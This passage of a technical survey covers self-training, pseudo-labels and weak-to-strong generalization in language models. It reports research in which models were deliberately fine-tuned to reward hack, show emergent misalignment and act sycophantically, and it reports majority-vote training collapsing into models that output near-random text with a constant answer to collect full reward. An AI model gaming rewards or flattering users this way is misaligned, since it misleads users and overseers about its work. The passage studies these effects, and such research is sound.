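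By this definition, majority pseudo-labels are the model's own predictions, apart from sampling error. The student therefore starts out agreeing with the pseudo-labels, like the copy of the teacher in the theory. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer to a prompt drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether or not it is right. For a prompt considered alone, training can make the model give its most likely answer more often but can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

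This explains part of the gains. If a model's most frequent answer is right but it gives that answer only 60 percent of the time, training can raise its accuracy on that question to 100 percent without correcting any pseudo-labels. PaLM could have gained up to 17.9 points on GSM8K this way, rising from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

It can't explain why the majority answers themselves improved. Zuo and colleagues tracked a smaller Qwen model on AMC and found that its majority answers became more accurate during training. Because they trained and tested on the same questions, some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. Training on other questions probably caused these changes. Expansion between similar problems could explain this, but the model may also have learned a generally useful way of solving problems or of finishing an answer within the length limit. Accuracy alone isn't enough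 to distinguish these explanations.

### How majority training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran the same kind of training for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems and tested it on other problems. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on true answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. Trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, it reached 75 percent of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

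The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems, after more than two passes through the data.

This is the constant student that Wei and colleagues excluded with a size constraint when they trained without pseudo-labels. Fixed pseudo-labels normally exclude it too. Suppose the majority answers to 1,000 problems are all different. A model that answers 0 to every problem matches at most one label if the labels are fixed to those majority answers, but it matches all 1,000 if the labels come from its own current answers.

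Shafayat and colleagues tested this remedy by computing the majority labels once, from the original model, and training on those. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers, also helped. So did training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without true answers by choosing those with the strongest majorities.

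Training on a small test set can avoid this collapse for another reason. When they trained on the 30 AIME problems alone, the model settled on a stable answer to nearly every problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once all samples agree, the model receives no further signal to change.

Later experiments found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority training on MATH made three Qwen models sharply worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions. On two unrelated problems, its written reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for maximum speed, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned the full reward.

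Majority training can also reinforce wrong answers that differ from problem to problem. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 45 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. The wrong answer wins a vote of 64 samples about three times in four, and each win raises its share in later votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and uses an external tool to check the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the period in which correct answers lose their majority the extinction window. Its method tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the leading answer has recently changed, neither of which requires true labels.

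More samples from the same model don't solve this problem, because they tend to repeat its systematic mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares three rewards for training on math problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the reward was for matching the model's own majority answer, 4.5 points for matching a consensus of other models, and 5.5 points for matching the true answer. The gap between the first two is only 15 questions out of 500, but it is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model often doesn't repeat the first model's stable errors. The consensus improves the pseudo-labels before training, so the result doesn't show that the student corrected any of them.

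### Searching for labels that predict each other

Another approach compares labels across different examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searched for a set of "True" and "False" labels that the model finds coherent. The score of a labeled set D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labeled examples) − I(D).

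The first term is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ after seeing all the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "True", and α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label and repairs contradictions. It always keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps others, less often as the search goes on.

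The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Labels from the search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Judging TruthfulQA answers | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the better assistant reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |

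The theory's definitions fit these tasks better than free-form answers because each example has a single label. But the search has no neighborhoods. Two examples influence each other if the label of one changes the model's prediction for the other, and they may have little else in common. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) instead analyzes such methods as regularization toward the pretrained model.

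The logical rules do link specific examples, though in the opposite way from neighbors. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must have different labels, which excludes the solution in which every example has the same label. Without the rules, the search almost always reached that solution on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

The search also fails when the model wouldn't come up with the desired concept on its own. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as "better." They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the resulting labels led to accuracy no better than guessing. The model may well have applied another standard consistently. Similarly, a model that revises its answers can become more consistent about a standard that its developers don't share.

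Wen and colleagues compared the labels from their search with true labels, some of which they had flipped at random to make the two sets equally accurate. They put each set in the model's prompt as examples. The labels from the search led to much better predictions, even though random errors should be the easiest for neighbors to correct. Scattered errors therefore aren't always less harmful than systematic ones. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the model learned from the prompt without a consistency penalty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the labels from the search worked better because they matched the model's own understanding of the task.

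### Judging answers and producing them

Self-revision usually relies on the model recognizing its own bad answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this ability can contribute. A model answers each question many times, judges its own answers and keeps the ones it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

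For example, suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the kept answers are right and the gap is 9 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be 0, however accurate the answers were.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models released before 2025. On factual questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, including the largest, which answered 41 percent correctly. They suggest a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so judging its answer adds little. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right only 8.8 percent of the time but had a gap of 17 points. The three smaller models had gaps near zero, although checking a completed puzzle is easier than solving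 it.

Current models may judge their answers much better, but if self-revision relies on a similar judgment, it is likely to help more when checking an answer takes reasoning the model can do than when it takes a fact the model lacks.

A positive gap lowers the teacher's error e before the student sees the pseudo-labels. Pseudo-label correction would be a further gain. After one round on GSM8K, two of the Qwen-1.5 models exceeded the accuracy of the kept answers. Song and colleagues traced this to formatting, since the models had learned to put their answers where the grading program looked for them. They found no case in which the extra gain came from better reasoning.

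They also repeated the process. The gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. The chance of getting at least one right answer rose for a few attempts but fell for many attempts. The models were losing correct answers that they had produced only rarely. If a model stops giving the correct answer to a question and to similar questions, training on its answers to the similar questions can't correct its answer to the first.

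### Training on refined answers

*Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that majority voting needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Refining an answer doesn't require exact matching, so developers can refine ordinary text, as Bai and colleagues did in *Constitutional AI*.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in a particular way, then tested seven methods of training them on their own outputs. In one method, self-refinement, the model wrote a draft, reviewed it and produced an improved version, which became its training target.

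Self-refinement reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people or programs score its work, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points on average. It reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples, by 5.3 points. But it increased sycophancy by 7.8 points on math questions in which the user proposed a wrong answer and the model could either correct or confirm it.

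The researchers also trained some of the models on unrefined answers. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. The comparison suggests that refinement caused the rise in sycophancy, although results varied widely between runs.

Another method in the study matches the theory more closely because it pairs prompts explicitly. For example, one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while in the other the user says they think it is 14 and asks whether that is right. Both prompts have the same correct answer, 7, so they are proper neighbors. The researchers trained the model to respond to the second prompt as it had responded to the first. A related method made the model's internal activations similar for both prompts.

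| Change in the rate of misbehavior | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The increase in sycophancy from matching responses could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. Matching activations reduced it in only 2 of 20. Africa and Mani explain that the models were already so sycophantic that their responses to the plain prompts often had the same flaw. Training for consistency then spread a bad response from one prompt to its neighbor. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy by applying the same methods to ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts were usually sound.

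This is what we'd expect if consistency spreads whichever response is already common among neighbors. But the evidence for that explanation is indirect. Africa and Mani judged how stable each flaw was by comparing labels from a small and a large model on the same prompts, which diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The theory is about one teacher's labels on neighboring prompts, which could behave differently.

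Wrong labels alone don't explain some of their other results. Replacing part of the training data with responses from a stronger model made training less effective at reducing reward hacking, and selecting among several responses had little effect on most flaws. The researchers think the general style and distribution of the training responses mattered more.

Training also made models more compliant with harmful requests, which the targeted tests would have missed. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Sycophancy increased mainly in base models. In the Llama models already trained to follow instructions, it changed by only −0.2 points on average. Each model went through a single round of this training, so the results don't establish whether further rounds would strengthen or reverse these changes.

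## Can a student outperform its labels without expansion?

The expansion theorems give sufficient conditions for correction, not necessary ones. If texts turned out not to expand, a student might still improve on its labels, but the theorems couldn't explain why.

A student can correct its labels without expansion, as a small example shows. Suppose the examples are the whole numbers from −10 to −1 and from 1 to 10, with the negative numbers in one class and the positive numbers in the other. If permitted alterations move an example by at most 0.1, no example has a neighbor other than itself, so c is 1. The teacher mislabels 3 and −7, and the student can only choose a dividing point and call everything above it positive. Dividing at 0 disagrees with two labels, while moving the point past any example disagrees with at least three. The student therefore divides at 0 and corrects both mistakes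 because of the limit on the rules it can choose, whereas in the expansion theory neighbors make the correction possible.

### From weak teachers to strong students

Much of the work on other explanations began with an experiment by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 on true labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) recount in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on various tasks but didn't do as well as when it was trained on true labels. The more it disagreed with GPT-2, the more it gained. Burns and colleagues also found larger gains when training updated the whole network instead of only a final linear layer.

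The weak teacher was meant to represent people supervising a more capable AI system. Both models are now far behind current ones, but the result still needs explaining, and several explanations fit it.

Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later tested this term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, using small GPT-2 and Qwen models that learned to judge which answers people or models prefer. It raised accuracy for all six pairs of models on one dataset, by up to 1.7 points, but for only one of six pairs on another.

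### Random mistakes and fixed ones

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 negative film reviews, 200 contain the word "incredible". One labeler reads each review correctly but flips the label with 20 percent probability. Another labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative otherwise. Each mislabels about 200 reviews.

The first labeler's mistakes average out. Among the 200 reviews with "incredible", about 160 have the right label, so a student that learns the most common label for such reviews gets all of them right. Even with only 25 of these reviews, the chance that most labels are wrong is about 0.04 percent. The second labeler gets all 200 wrong, so more reviews only make the student more certain that "incredible" means positive.

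In general, suppose that a share p(x) of reviews with features x are truly positive, and that every label flips with the same probability ε. The share labeled positive is then

ε + (1 − 2ε) · p(x).

If ε is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when p(x) is, so the most common label stays right without any assumption about neighborhoods. But the student could still memorize each flipped label, so it has to learn a rule that covers many reviews at once.

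A trained teacher is more like the second labeler. Its mistakes depend on the input, and if it always outputs its most likely label, running it again on the same input gives the same label. Sampling several labels from a language model averages out only the mistakes that vary between samples.

### Regularization

Regularization limits how closely a model fits its training data, for example by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes regularization in ridge regression, which fits a linear rule by minimizing the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The teacher trains on noisy true labels, and the student trains on the teacher's predictions for new examples.

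One of their simulations uses 500 input dimensions and 2,000 labeled examples. The noise has variance 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to about 1. With the best penalty for the teacher, λ = 0.25, its squared error is 0.236 above the unavoidable noise. Without a penalty, the teacher fits too much of the noise, and this excess error rises to 0.333.

Suppose the teacher was trained without a penalty, and a student trains on its labels for unlimited examples with a penalty of 1/3. The student multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. This reduces the error caused by noise to 0.188 but adds 0.063 because it also shrinks the correct part of each coefficient. The student's excess error is 0.25, a quarter less than the teacher's.

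Moniri and Hassani prove that a student of this kind can do better than its teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below its best value. In that case, if the student has more unlabeled examples than dimensions, any sufficiently small student penalty helps. With fewer examples, the student's penalty must lie in a middle range, and sometimes no penalty works.

A lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct labels. Multiplying all the coefficients by 0.75 shrinks each prediction but doesn't change its sign. If the task were to predict only the sign, this student would make exactly the same mistakes as the teacher.

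Early stopping can also change the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the top layer. The teacher has few units and the student has many.

For example, suppose the target is (1, 0) and the teacher's only feature always mixes the two components in a ratio of 3 to 1. The teacher's best fit is then (0.9, 0.3), with a squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. After training by gradient descent for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−st) of a component with strength s, so it learns stronger components faster. If the strengths are 1 and 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99.3 percent of the teacher's first component but only 4.9 percent of the second, which is all error because the target's second component is 0. The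 student's squared error is then about 0.011. By t = 1,000, it has learned both components almost completely, and its error is back at 0.10.

Stopping early doesn't restore the 0.1 missing from the teacher's first component, so an error of about 0.01 remains. Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If we divide squared error by the average square of the target, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's error. With a teacher error of 0.10, the student's error is at least 0.0075. The limit doesn't apply to a student whose pretrained weights already contain information about the target.

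*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that students with a common type of unit can achieve this quadratic improvement, under an added assumption about the features' behavior. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* finds that a student's error can follow a different scaling law from its teacher's, so the student's advantage need not be a constant factor.

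### What the student already knows

Pretraining may give the student information that the teacher lacks. In the second model of Moniri and Hassani, the student starts with a guess about the direction of the true coefficients and applies a weaker penalty along that direction. It can then outperform even a teacher with the best ordinary penalty.

If the student's guess has a correlation of 0.98 with the true direction, and the student keeps only the part of the teacher's rule that lies along that guess, its excess error is 0.093, compared with 0.236 for the earlier teacher. The teacher's noise is spread across all 500 directions, so hardly any of it lies along any single direction. In the simulations, students with poor guesses never outperformed this teacher.

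The third model separates easy knowledge from hard knowledge. In Moniri and Hassani's example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part from its labels. The student already has the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the teacher. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's weights align with both parts after one gradient step. They don't derive the student's test error, and they warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard part.

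A very poor teacher can still be useful to a student with suitable features. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a setting in which the teacher's labels approach random guessing as the problem grows. The student still learns to classify correctly under some conditions, but under others it ends up guessing too.

A student's prior knowledge can correct a mistake even if the teacher mislabels every neighbor of that example, provided the student's pretrained features make the wrong rule hard to fit. Correction through expansion requires some correctly labeled neighbors.

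### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar and colleagues relate the student's gain to its misfit, the average squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's. Their simplest theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The rules available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two available rules is also available.
2. One of these rules is exactly right.
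3. The student finds the available rule closest to the teacher's predictions.

They conclude that

student's squared error ≤ teacher's squared error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof treats rules as points in space. The student is the point of the convex set closest to the teacher, and the truth is another point of that set. The directions from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

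Linear rules on fixed features form a convex set, so training only a network's last layer meets the first assumption. The second assumption is harder to meet, and without it the bound can fail. Charikar and colleagues predicted a property of molecules using eight small teachers and a larger student. The student's true error exceeded the bound, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases. The bound was still useful for choosing a teacher, since the student with the lowest bound also had the lowest true error.

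Misfit can be measured without true labels, but you can't tell from its size whether the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network teach the worse one, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy. A student may disagree with its teacher because it can't represent the teacher's mistakes or because it can't represent the truth.

The original theorem covers only squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy. The rules a typical classifier can learn don't form a convex set, so the paper also analyzes mixtures of k students, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

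Xu and colleagues remove the convexity requirement by averaging over the teachers that training could have produced. Suppose the right prediction is 12, and a teacher predicts 9 or 17, each with probability 1/2, depending on which examples it trained on. Its expected squared error is (9 + 25)/2 = 17. A student that predicts the average, 13, has a squared error of 1. The reduction of 16 is the variance of the teachers' predictions, and the remaining 1 is the square of their shared bias. The theorem guarantees an improvement if the student comes close enough to the average of the teachers that could have produced that student.

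Xu and colleagues prove that a student with one teacher comes close to this average in a linear example with a very large student and fewer unlabeled examples than input dimensions. But in that example, the average teacher's predictions shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows, so almost everything an individual teacher predicts is noise. A student with half as many examples as dimensions learns half of this noise. As the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, the student learns all of the noise and the gain disappears. In the expansion theory, by contrast, more unlabeled examples can only strengthen the guarantee.

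They also approximated the average directly by training several teachers on separate data and averaging their predictions. Students trained on these averaged labels had a lower test loss than students trained on one teacher's labels, mainly because the variance fell. However, bias made up most of the loss, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that the teachers share.

### Sharpening

A model can also improve by learning to give in one attempt an answer it could previously find only by searching. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In their simplest method, the model writes N responses to each prompt, then trains on the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

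Searching helps because a model writes one word at a time. Suppose the first word of its answer is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After "No", it always continues the same way, so that answer has probability 0.4. A model that picks the most likely word at each step begins with "Yes" and misses the most likely complete answer, which begins with "No".

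Let π(y|x) be the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and let y⋆(x) be the most likely response. The method can select y⋆(x) only if it appears among the samples, so the cost depends on the coverage coefficient

C = the average over prompts of 1/π(y⋆(x)|x).

If y⋆(x) has probability 0.5 for half of the prompts and 0.01 for the rest, C is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 100 = 51. The difficult prompts contribute 50 of the 51. For one of these prompts, the chance of drawing y⋆(x) at least once is 63 percent with 100 samples and 95 percent with 300.

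Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the method works if it has enough prompts and enough samples per prompt, and the student can imitate the selected responses. Limiting failures to at most a fraction ε of prompts requires on the order of C/ε samples per prompt, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, for any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities, the total number of samples must grow in proportion to C in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new responses can avoid this limit under further assumptions.

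The guarantee concerns likely responses, whether or not they are correct, so sharpening can reinforce mistakes, just as training on majority answers can. But in some tasks, likely responses tend to be correct. When one small model solved MATH problems, its correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses was often more accurate than selecting a response word by word. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also helped in the cases the researchers tried.

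Training on the most likely complete response differs from training on the majority answer. Suppose ten responses, each with probability 5 percent, end in 18, and one response with probability 20 percent ends in 36. The most common final answer is 18, but the most likely complete response ends in 36.

The selected responses are the pseudo-labels here, and the proof requires only that the student imitate them. Sharpening can therefore explain why a student outperforms the original model's ordinary answers, but not why it would outperform the selected ones. The same distinction applies to self-revision, where a student can improve on the first drafts just by copying the revisions.

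### When the teacher and student are the same model

Some of these explanations depend on a difference between teacher and student that disappears when they are the same model.

| Explanation | Does it apply to the same model? | Evidence for it over expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes average out | Yes, for mistakes that vary between samples | Combining repeated labels for a single example corrects as many mistakes as training does |
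| Regularization | Yes, if the teacher was under-regularized or the student starts from other weights | Correction appears partway through training and then disappears, although the student stays equally consistent |
| Better prior knowledge | Only if the teacher failed to use what it knew | The student corrects mistakes whose neighbors all have wrong labels |
| Limited choice of rules, measured by misfit | Not if the student can copy the teacher exactly | The gain disappears once a more flexible student can copy the teacher, although consistency is still rewarded |
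| Sharpening | Yes | The gains come only from prompts whose most likely response was already right |

A student's starting weights affect whether early stopping can filter out the teacher's mistakes. A student that starts from the teacher's weights already makes those mistakes, so stopping early preserves them. In *Constitutional AI*, the student started from a pretrained model instead, so early stopping could in principle have filtered out some mistakes.

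The misfit theorem gives no improvement if the teacher's rule is available to the student, because the closest available rule is then the teacher's own and the misfit is zero. Self-revision may be an exception, because the teacher's rule can depend on a critique that isn't in the student's input. But the theorem still requires the *correct* rule to be available from the prompt alone and the student's rules to form a convex set. The second condition isn't generally true when all of a network's weights change.

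True labels in the training data are another possible source of improvement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?*, prove that repeated self-training can improve a small network of the same form as its teacher, without assuming expansion. Each round's loss includes examples with true labels as well as pseudo-labels. With only half the true labels that supervised learning would need, training moves toward a point at most about 71 percent of the way from the initial weights to the correct ones. More unlabeled examples bring the network closer to that point. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and an initial network already fairly close to the correct one. Removing the true labels and keeping everything else the same could test this explanation.
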